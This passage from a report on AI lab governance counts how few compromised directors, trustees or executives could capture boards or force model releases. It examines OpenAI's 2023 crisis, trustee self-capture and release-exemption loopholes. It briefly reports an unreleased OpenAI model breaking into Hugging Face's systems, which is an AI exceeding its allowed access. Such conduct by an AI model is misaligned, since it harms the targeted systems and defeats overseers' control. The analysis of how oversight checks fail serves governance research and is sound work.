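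But the overlap made it much harder for the Foundation to correct a compromised company board. Four corrupt company directors would also have been half of the Foundation's board, leaving the four honest directors one vote short of the five needed to remove them. The corrupt directors could therefore have controlled the company and blocked their own removal. If the two boards had no members in common, an adversary would have needed eight people to do both.

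The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, attached conditions to the restructuring. When the company's directors make safety and security decisions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The chair of the Foundation's safety committee can't sit on the company's board. Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors, including that chair, who weren't on it.

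The last condition might or might not solve the problem, depending on how OpenAI met it.

| Foundation directors | Company directors, all also at the Foundation | Corrupt directors needed to control the company | Honest directors left at the Foundation | Votes needed to remove the corrupt directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

If one director leaves the company's board, as in the second row, four corrupt directors can still block their own removal. If the Foundation adds a ninth director from outside, the honest directors have just enough votes to remove them, but only if all five attend and agree. Adding several outsiders would leave room for an absence or an honest disagreement.

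The requirement to consider only the mission doesn't change these numbers. It legally protects honest directors who turn down a profitable release, and gives the attorneys general grounds to act against directors who ignore it. But a bribed director can still claim to have voted for the mission, and an investigation would probably come after the vote.

### Companies that one or two people control

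Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, held about 61% of its shareholder votes in 2025 through shares that carry ten votes each. He can elect and remove every director, so only one person would have to be compromised to control the board. Adding independent directors may improve the advice he receives, but he would still control the board alone.

At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, Larry Page and Sergey Brin each held roughly a quarter of the votes in 2025. Together they held slightly more than half, which is enough to choose the board. If only one were compromised, the other could still outvote him with the support of about half of the remaining votes.

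Elon Musk held about 79% of the votes at SpaceX before it absorbed xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026. If he still has a majority after the merger and later share sales, SpaceX is in the same position as Meta.

| Company | Smallest group that can control the board with everyone present |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 directors, or 3 trustees and 1 director |
| OpenAI, with its membership at the end of 2025 | 4 directors |
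| Alphabet | 2 shareholders |
| Meta | 1 shareholder |
| SpaceX, if Musk still has a majority | 1 shareholder |

A company isn't always harder to corrupt because more people would have to be compromised. Someone worth hundreds of billions of dollars is almost impossible to bribe, while four directors of ordinary means might each accept a bribe. But wealth doesn't protect anyone from deception or blackmail. And if a controlling shareholder simply makes a bad decision, no one inside the company can overrule him.

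### Protection from investors, or power in a few hands?

In its registration statement, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", KSL reports. The argument for founder control is that a lab may need to delay a profitable model, and shareholders who could replace the directors might not allow it. Anthropic's Class A shareholders can't replace the directors, since the company warns in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

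The same rules stop an adversary from buying board seats. After Anthropic went public, Amazon owned 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, but their Class N shares carry no vote on general matters. Without the founders' share, the three seats would go to whoever could persuade the holders of most Class A votes, who at a large listed company can be a fairly small number of fund managers.

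The argument against founder control is that it removes a check on the founders. If four of the seven were deceived or coerced, all the other shareholders together couldn't outvote them. Popular AI presents both arguments as having merit. The structure may protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but it leaves judgements about safety and acceptable use to a small group for years.

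Evidence from the stock market doesn't settle the question. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on technology companies that have gone public in the US since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But this may be because investors accept founder control more readily at companies they already expect to do well. High returns are also poor evidence of careful decisions about safety, since a reckless release can be profitable.

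Taking away investors' votes also doesn't remove their influence. Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses rent. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. Zinner stresses that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. But if a supplier threatened to withhold money or chips, every director would face the threat at once, whoever had elected them.

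Anthropic's structure addresses both concerns better than control by a single founder. Investors can't take over the board, and the founders can fill only three of its seven seats. That advantage depends on the trust choosing directors who will oppose the founders when necessary. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body", and trustees without expertise in AI safety may struggle to tell which candidates would recognise a dangerous decision.

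The trust could start by filling the two seats that were empty in the autumn. With a seventh director, the chief executive and two colleagues could no longer win a vote at a fully attended meeting. A fifth trustee would raise the number of trustees needed to block the trust from two to three.

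## Can a board enforce its vote and recover from capture?

The counts so far show how many people it takes to decide a board's vote, but other people have to carry out the decision. In November 2023, OpenAI's board had enough votes to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he had his job back five days later. Much of the evidence about that week comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, who helped found it and now runs a competitor. Former directors and executives gave sworn testimony in 2025 and at the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

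### Four votes out of six

OpenAI's non-profit controlled the business, and the non-profit's board had six members. Altman was the company's chief executive, Greg Brockman its president and Ilya Sutskever its chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University.

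On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman and remove him and Brockman from the board. The board had six members, so a majority required all four of their votes.

In January 2023 the board had nine members, so the same four people would have been one vote short of a majority. Three directors left that year and nobody replaced them, which made four votes enough. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible while most directors were clearly friendly with Altman.

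### What the directors had heard

Toner testified that no single event led to the vote. Fortune (2026) quotes her describing "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Her best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which the directors learned about from social media, according to Daily Journal. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that this didn't surprise Toner, who had come to believe that Altman "was not motivated to help the board" oversee the company. Toner had gone further in a 2024 interview, accusing him of "outright lying to the board" in some cases (Fortune, 2024).

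Other witnesses described what computer scientists call equivocation. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

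The remedy for equivocation is to compare messages, and some of the directors did. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the request of the three outside directors and sent it only to them, in a disappearing email. He said he kept it from Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the discussions go away.

But much of the memo came from Murati, including most or all of the screenshots, and Sutskever didn't check her accounts with the other people involved. In one section, he accused Altman of lying to her about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought of a safety review for GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not asked Kwon, and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

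When four directors rely on one witness, their votes are not fully independent. Toner had her own experience to draw on, so the case against Altman didn't rest entirely on Murati. Murati's evidence was also hard to interpret. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field judged that Murati's documents "mostly confuse her own story".

### Altman's account

Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He said he hadn't known about some of the accusations and criticised how the directors handled his removal. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) quotes him as calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

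The ChatGPT launch may also have seemed less important beforehand than it does now. OpenAI presented the product as a research preview, and developers could already use similar models.

Altman's accusers had interests of their own. Sutskever and Murati both later founded rival AI companies, and Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI when he testified. Musk was seeking about $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal, according to DW. Musk's lawyers chose which testimony to put to Altman, including a former director's phrase "toxic culture of lying".

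After the crisis, two new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI said the firm had found that the old board had the authority to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Several people who worked closely with him agree that he kept directors poorly informed, though their accounts don't settle whether he meant to deceive them. Whether or not he did, the board acted within its powers but could not make its decision last a week.

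### How the decision came undone

The board made Murati interim chief executive and announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. It gave employees little further explanation. Brockman and Pachocki resigned the same day.

On Saturday, the company's executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would defeat its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission, but he disagreed.

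The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever, who opposed it, recalled that the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. Almost the entire staff threatened to accept. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, and the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

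Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. He signed a letter supporting Altman's return, and The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he later expressed regret for his part in the dismissal.

Sutskever changed his mind and backed Altman, but D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still outvote him three to one because Altman and Brockman were no longer on the board. The three gave way because they might have been left in control of a company with hardly any staff.

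Under the agreement, Altman returned as chief executive. Of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. The old directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman stayed off the board at first, and Altman accepted the investigation. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### When people without votes have a veto

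The four directors were a forcing set for the decision to remove Altman, but they could not carry it out alone. To replace him, they also needed a successor whom employees would follow, enough employees to run the company, and a supplier willing to keep providing computers. People without votes have an informal veto when they can stop a decision from taking effect by refusing to cooperate.

A single event can lead hundreds of employees to exercise an informal veto together, so the veto may be easier to corrupt than it looks. If a lab with 770 employees needs two-thirds of them to keep operating, 257 have to leave before it stops, but they may not decide separately. Microsoft's offer reached everyone at once and made leaving much less risky. Signing a letter is also safer once hundreds of colleagues have signed it, and refusing could be awkward if the dismissed executive returns.

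The veto gives more protection when a decision takes more people to carry out. A captured board that wanted to spend a year building weapons for a dictator would need hundreds of engineers to cooperate, and they could refuse. To hand over a copy of the model weights, it might need only two or three people, and the rest of the staff could find out too late to stop them. Informal vetoes therefore tend to be weakest against fast, irreversible decisions.

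They can also defeat oversight if the person under review controls the jobs, money or information of the people who hold them. A chief executive who has hired most of the staff, and whose departure would lower the value of their shares, can call on them to resist the board. Employees can do this in good faith. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had one sentence of explanation from the directors and a great deal of contact with Altman, so many may sincerely have thought the board was wrong.

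What the objectors demand matters too. Engineers who refuse to release a model stop that release but leave the overseers in place. If employees demand that the directors resign and succeed, they also change who makes every later decision.

OpenAI's directors could have prepared better by recruiting a successor, speaking to Microsoft and deciding which evidence to publish. But anyone they consulted could have warned Altman, and he and Brockman needed only one more director to block the vote. If each of five people consulted had an independent 10% chance of warning him, the chance of at least one warning would have been 41%. Sutskever later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

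A board can avoid part of this dilemma by preparing before it suspects anyone. It can name an emergency successor, decide how it will explain a dismissal to staff, and agree with major suppliers that service will continue. These plans attract little attention if the board renews them every year.

### Replacing overseers faster than they fall

So far, this report has assumed a fixed number of compromised overseers, but an adversary can also compromise different board members over time. Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung studied this problem for computer networks in 1991. In their model, an intruder moves from machine to machine and may control every one of them at some point. The network stays secure as long as the intruder never controls too many machines at once.

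The defence is to repeatedly restore machines to a clean state and replace the secrets they hold, so that whatever the intruder learned earlier stops being useful. The limit on compromised machines therefore applies to each period between renewals, not to the network's whole lifetime.

For a board, suppose an adversary can compromise one member every a months, and an honest newcomer takes over each seat every T months. Anyone compromised today must have fallen within the last T months, so the number compromised at once is at most

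T / a, rounded up.

If a is nine months, one-year terms allow at most two compromised members at a time, and two-year terms allow three. A five-member board that decides by majority is therefore safe against this adversary with one-year terms but not with two-year terms.

A bribed director who is re-elected is still bribed, so re-election doesn't work like restarting a computer from a clean copy, which removes an intruder. One-year terms help only if someone seriously re-examines each director or brings in new ones. But new directors know less about the company, so rapid turnover makes the board depend more on what executives tell it.

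### How a captured majority keeps its seats

Renewal also needs a clean source of replacements. Trustees who elect their own successors don't have one if most of them are compromised.

In a hypothetical trust of five members, A to E, one seat comes up each year and all five trustees vote on who fills it. An adversary has captured A, B and C. The seats of D and E, the two honest trustees, come up first.

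| Year | Seat | Vote for the adversary's candidate | Compromised trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3 of 5 |
| 1 | D | 3 to 2 | 4 of 5 |
| 2 | E | 4 to 1 | 5 of 5 |
| 3 | A | 5 to 0 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 | B | 5 to 0 | 5 of 5 |
| 5 | C | 5 to 0 | 5 of 5 |

After five years, the adversary controls every seat, even if none of the original trustees remain. Term limits wouldn't help, because A, B and C can choose allies to succeed them.

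When trustees choose their own successors, honest trustees can replace a captured minority, but a captured majority becomes permanent. If an adversary had a 0.12% chance of capturing a majority each year, it would have about a 2.4% chance of controlling the trust after 20 years.

Barring outgoing trustees from voting on their own seats helps a little. If A's seat came up first, B and C would tie two-two with D and E, and the outcome would depend on the tie-breaking rule. If A stayed until the trustees agreed on a successor, the capture would continue. If an independent outsider filled the seat, honest trustees would regain the majority. But if D's seat came up first, A, B and C would outvote E three to one. If the seats came up in random order, there would be a 60% chance that a compromised trustee's seat came first.

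An outside appointer gives the trust a way to recover from capture, but attackers can also target the appointer. Staggered terms, under which only some seats come up for appointment at a time, slow both the recovery and the attack.

| Who fills the seats | All five seats every year | One seat a year |
|---|---|---|
| Honest outsider, three compromised members at the start | Honest majority within 1 year | Honest majority within 1 to 3 years |
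| Compromised outsider, five honest members at the start | Compromised majority within 1 year | Compromised majority within 3 years |
| The members, three of them compromised | No recovery | No recovery |

A lab that trusts its appointer less than its board should stagger board members' terms. If it worries more about the board, it should have all the terms end together, or let the appointer remove members early for stated reasons.

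Self-appointment does keep investors, executives and politicians from choosing the people who check them, which is why Anthropic gave this power to its trustees. A middle option is to let trustees choose their successors by four votes out of five and have an outsider fill any seat they can't agree on. Three compromised trustees could then no longer install allies, although two could force the choice to go to the outsider.

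### Signatures that identify the culprits

Someone has to discover that a board has been captured before anyone can repair it. In 2021, Peiyao Sheng and colleagues studied what an investigator can prove after more members of a computer system have lied than it was built to tolerate. They looked at several signed voting systems with n = 3t + 1 members, designed to tolerate at most t liars. They found that if such a system reaches contradictory decisions, an investigator can identify at least t + 1 of the culprits, even if up to 2t members lied.

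On a board of seven that needs five votes to act, any two groups large enough to win share at least three members. If "release" and "hold" each receive five signatures, at least three members wrongly signed both. Comparing the signatures shows who they are, but too late to prevent the contradiction.

This method catches equivocation but not bribery. If five bribed directors all vote to release a dangerous model, they sign one consistent resolution, so there is no contradiction to detect. Their signatures show who approved the release, but an investigator still has to find out why.

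Good minutes make that easier by recording the evidence directors saw, the objections they raised and the conflicts of interest they declared. OpenAI's crisis left a poorer record. The main document was a memo sent by disappearing email, and the public learned its contents mostly through a lawsuit years later. Sutskever had feared a leak, so it would have been safer to leave a sealed copy with an outside lawyer.

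### Reporting to someone outside

Minutes are of little use if the only people who read them are compromised. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some employees a way to bypass those readers. It covers employees of large AI developers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone in the company with the power to investigate.

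The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and pass its reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company must not pass it to that person. Such a channel deals with the problem that led Sutskever to send his memo secretly.

But the law might not have covered the complaints of 2023, most of which concerned candour and management. It mainly addresses dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it leaves out many employees whose jobs don't involve safety. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation of the law's reporting and transparency duties, which is little for a lab with tens of billions of dollars in annual commitments.

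An attorney general's power over charities goes further. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can investigate OpenAI's non-profit and ask a court to intervene if its directors betray its purpose, and the conditions they attached to its restructuring give them specific promises to enforce. Even if an adversary captured every director, either office could still go to court.

Both offices act slowly and depend on information from inside the lab, so they are better at repairing a captured board than at stopping its first bad decision. They also have less authority over a company that no charity controls. The original design of Anthropic's trust instead let the company and groups of long-standing shareholders enforce its terms in court. Those shareholders could restrain trustees who misbehaved, but might have little reason to challenge trustees who approved a profitable risk.

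### Should safety-minded staff resign?

Employees who distrust their lab's leaders can leave instead. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, urged others to leave too. He argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

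Bengio accepted that there are "real reasons" to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he warned that people deceive themselves about such reasons. He said he had once minimised the dangers of his own research because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He also had an interest in whether people stayed, since he was recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI.

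The main counterargument is that resignations leave less careful people in charge. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, described former colleagues who feel trapped between staying and taking part in possible harm, and letting "less conscientious people take their place". A hypothetical lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 would object to a dangerous release. If 100 of the objectors leave and the lab replaces them with typical recruits, a fifth of whom would object, the share of objectors falls from 20% to 12%.

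The writer Scott Alexander makes a broader version of this case against what he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the view that safety-minded companies and employees should stop regardless of what their rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises his argument that a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that without one, people's safety will depend on careful companies being at the front of the race. Alexander argues that telling careful people to quit would undermine those companies' ability to stay there.

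Mowshowitz agrees that the world should prepare for the failure of a pause, but doubts that a moderate number of resignations would hurt. Even if a pause fails, they might help by slowing the race and alerting the public. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the second plan itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that it amounts to the same policy as a more openly domineering plan, in which people who consider themselves "the good guys" speed up to stay ahead of everyone else.

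Buterin's objection exposes a weakness in the arithmetic, which assumes that the people who stay will always be careful. Ostrovsky and Yung's model suggests assuming instead that overseers can be compromised at any time. Someone who stays for years, with a growing shareholding and many friends at the company, may gradually stop objecting, and their presence then reassures outsiders even though they no longer act as a check.

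When an overseer with a vote leaves, the effect depends on the voting rule. Suppose a group of seven overseers decides by a majority of the members who remain. Two are compromised, and honest ones start to resign and nobody replaces them.

| Honest overseers who resign | Votes needed | Can the two compromised overseers block? | Can they force approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 7 | No | No |
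| 1 | 4 of 6 | No | No |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | No | No |
| 3 | 3 of 4 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | Yes | Yes |

If the rule always required four votes, the two could never force an approval, no matter how many others left, but they could block one after only two resignations. In both cases, a compromised leader who picked the replacements could take control sooner.

Most people who resign have no vote to give up, so they have to weigh their influence inside the lab against what they could achieve by speaking out. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public interest in AI risk, which came partly from Coxon's resignation and partly from calls for a slowdown by the AI companies' own chief executives.

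People can also raise an alarm without resigning. Senior people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning (Nolan, 2026: *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Benton chose to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks, because he doubted that governments would restrain AI while outsiders couldn't see what the labs were doing.

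An overseer whose refusal can stop a dangerous action removes a safeguard by leaving, so they should usually stay and refuse. The case for leaving is stronger for someone whose objections have no effect and whose work mainly helps the lab move faster. Employees can also threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's did in 2023. That threat is much more powerful than separate resignations, but safety-minded people who have already left can't join it.

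## Who can release a model, and who can stop a release?

Many people at a lab can object to a new model, but only the few named in the lab's published framework can refuse to release it. The person who decides when the framework applies can sometimes avoid a vote.

### From risk report to release

Anthropic's experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues comment on the draft, and the lab usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. In ordinary cases, the board and the trustees receive the decision, the report and the internal comments only afterwards.

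Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so most new models don't get one of their own. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve releases. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis of any new public model it decides is significantly more capable than the ones it has already analysed.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then estimates the remaining risk and advises the chief executive, who can reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. For a model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. Astra was the first model to reach that level. It received the rating in September 2026 because it can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding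 each step.

It is less clear who will assess such models in future. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

At Google, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum decides whether to release a model. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. According to ConductAtlas, which summarises company policies, a corporate governance body must approve a safety case before the general release of models with the most dangerous capabilities. A safety case is a written argument that the lab has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. One analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's governance section "thin" and criticises its reliance on internal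 judgement.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk (advice) | Staff experts | Staff experts | Staff experts |
| Comment (advice) | Employees and usually outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Other experts inside Google |
| Decide (binding) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person they designate | Launch Review forum |
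| Reverse the decision (binding) | Board | Board | Google's senior management |

### How many people it takes

If both of Anthropic's decision-makers must agree, either can stop an ordinary release, but they may not be very independent of each other. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. If he still has it, both decision-makers are founders with similar shareholdings.

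When the case for release rests heavily on the risks that other developers already impose, the board and the trustees must approve too. With all seats filled and majority voting, a wrongful approval would then take eight people: the two executives, three more directors and three trustees. But the trustees can fill three board seats without anyone else's agreement, so if the adversary had time to replace three directors first, it would need only the two executives and three trustees.

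OpenAI's chief executive can approve a release alone, but the Safety and Security Committee can delay it (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*, 2024). The committee had four members in late 2025. If it decides by majority, an adversary who controlled the chief executive would also need to control two of the four members to keep the committee from delaying a release.

| Decision | Smallest group that can release the model | Smallest group that can stop it beforehand |
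|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary case | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic, when the board and trustees must approve | 8, or 5 with time to replace directors | 1 |
| OpenAI, if the committee doesn't act | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, if the committee is alert | 3 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Depends on the forum's size and voting rule | Depends on the forum's size and voting rule |

The last row could cover very different arrangements. Forcing a release would take five compromised members in a nine-person forum that votes by majority, but only one in a forum where the chair decides after hearing the others.

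On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Under the company's policy, he could have imposed the pause alone by withholding his approval.

### Three checks in a row

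A release procedure usually puts its checks in series, so a model has to pass one before it reaches the next. If three successive reviewers can each refuse, the procedure is equivalent to a 3-of-3 rule. But this works only if each reviewer has independent evidence.

Suppose a model is dangerous and three reviewers each run their own tests, which miss the danger 20% of the time. The chance that all three miss it is

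0.2³ = 0.8%.

Now suppose the reviewers run no tests and all believe the same report. If the report misses the danger 20% of the time, so do the reviewers, and the second and third reviews add nothing. An adversary then has to compromise only the report's author rather than all three reviewers.

| Arrangement | Chance that the dangerous model passes | People an adversary must compromise |
|---|---|---|
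| Each reviewer has separate evidence and can refuse | 0.8% | 3 |
| One of the three only advises, and the others ignore the advice | 4% | 2 |
| Two rely on one report, and the third runs separate tests | 4% | 2 |
| All three rely on one report | 20% | 1 |

Reviewing a model in sequence can weaken the checks further, because the last reviewer may assume that the first two were thorough, while the first may rely on the later ones to catch mistakes. A team can also keep revising a model and resubmitting it. If a reviewer has an independent 5% chance of missing the danger each time, the chance of at least one mistaken approval in ten attempts is about 40%. Reviewers should therefore see every earlier refusal and the reasons for it.

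Anthropic's executives, directors and trustees all read the same Risk Report. Amodei has acknowledged the difficulty that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Anthropic has some protection against a dishonest author. The decision-makers receive the internal comments along with the report, and at least 200 employees receive the final version without redactions. Someone who ran the original tests may notice that a result is missing. But these readers can only report the problem, and most see the final version after the decision.

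### Declaring that a rule doesn't apply

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval first.

Microsoft initially denied that the test had used OpenAI's new model, then confirmed that a small test had included results from an early version of GPT-4. It also confirmed that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand, but approved it later. Microsoft had both the model and the users, so it could begin without asking anyone. An adversary would therefore not have needed to corrupt any board members, however many there were.

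The 2023 dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether the joint board had to review the model at all. The journalist Keach Hagey writes in her 2025 biography of Sam Altman that Altman told Mira Murati the legal department considered a review unnecessary. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, who said he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. Even if this was an innocent misunderstanding, one person's account of a legal opinion could have removed the board from the decision.

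Labs have also made exceptions to their usual practice of publishing safety results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published its safety documentation only weeks later. The following month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model". In both cases, the company itself chose the label that exempted it from the practice, though neither case shows that the company skipped its internal tests.

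To count the people who can get round a rule, let r be the number needed to approve a release when the rule applies. Let x be the number needed to declare an exemption and then approve the release by the easier route, counting anyone who does both only once. The smallest group that can force a release is

min(r, x).

For Anthropic's stricter procedure, r is eight. But the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". If the officer and the chief executive decide that the comparison with other developers played only a minor role, they can approve the release themselves. In that case x is two, and the other six people give no protection.

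Anthropic has to include additional analysis in its report if it justifies a decision "partly" by comparing its risks with other developers', but it needs approval from the board and trustees only if the comparison plays "a major role". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the approval rule as covering decisions based partly on such a comparison, which would include more decisions. Honest people could disagree about whether a comparison plays a major role in a particular decision.

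Anthropic has a better rule for redactions. It must get an outside review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that an outside researcher would need. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each declare that a report omits such information, so the executives can't stop the board or the trust from doing so. However, Anthropic itself decides whether a model meets the "highly capable" standard, which GovAI calls "a very high bar".

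The lab could use the same approach for the approval rule by letting the board or the trust declare that a decision needs its consent. Executives would need to notify both bodies before a release, early enough for either to make that declaration. A short deadline for making it would limit the delay if somebody abused this power.

Anthropic employees can report a suspected breach anonymously, and at least one of the designated recipients is an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures. These measures could expose a false exemption, but probably after the release.

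### Changing a model without releasing one

A lab can change how a model behaves without releasing a new one by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Changing a few words can affect every user.

In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking for approval, and the company reversed it.

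In May, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. According to xAI, someone had changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

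The new checks were the most important part of the remedy, because xAI already had a review rule but its systems let someone ignore it. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a bad instruction, though only once it is in use. Neither measure helps much if the company approves a harmful change. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler during a 16-hour period after an update to the code behind its account on X. xAI apologised and blamed the update, but did not call it unauthorised.

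A rule about releases may also not cover internal use. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in summer 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A committee that reviewed only public releases would have had no reason to consider that model yet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a review before internal use.

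A new prompt, a weaker filter or wider internal access can each make a model more dangerous, even if its name and weights stay the same. Labs therefore need to define which changes require approval based on how those changes affect users and outsiders.

### Two safety committees

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its two members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

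With only two members, either can keep the committee from reaching a decision, which a third member would prevent.

But Anthropic's release policy assigns approval to the full board and the trust, and gives this committee no vote, so no member, compromised or honest, could use the committee to release a model or stop a release. The committee is mainly useful for giving the other directors a second opinion, and for that its members need their own access to evaluators. Narasimhan has experience seeking regulators' approval in the drug industry, but neither he nor Liddell has a background in AI research.

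OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power. Altman was a member when OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, but he left that September, when the company made it an independent committee of the board. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, so he can question a technical report without depending on OpenAI's staff to explain it.

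With a fifth member, it would take three compromised members to prevent a delay, instead of two. The number needed to act would stay the same. The committee could also let any two members impose a short delay.

The committee's record is hard to judge. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. If it never has, the company may be careful, or the committee may approve whatever it receives. Publishing the number of delays each year, without naming the models, would give outsiders some evidence.

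### What outside authorities can do now

The EU and California already require AI developers to explain their safety decisions, but neither requires a government official to approve a release.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models and requires developers to assess severe risks, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and assign responsibility for managing those risks. Developers must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it, or up to 15 working days later if they provide an interim report.

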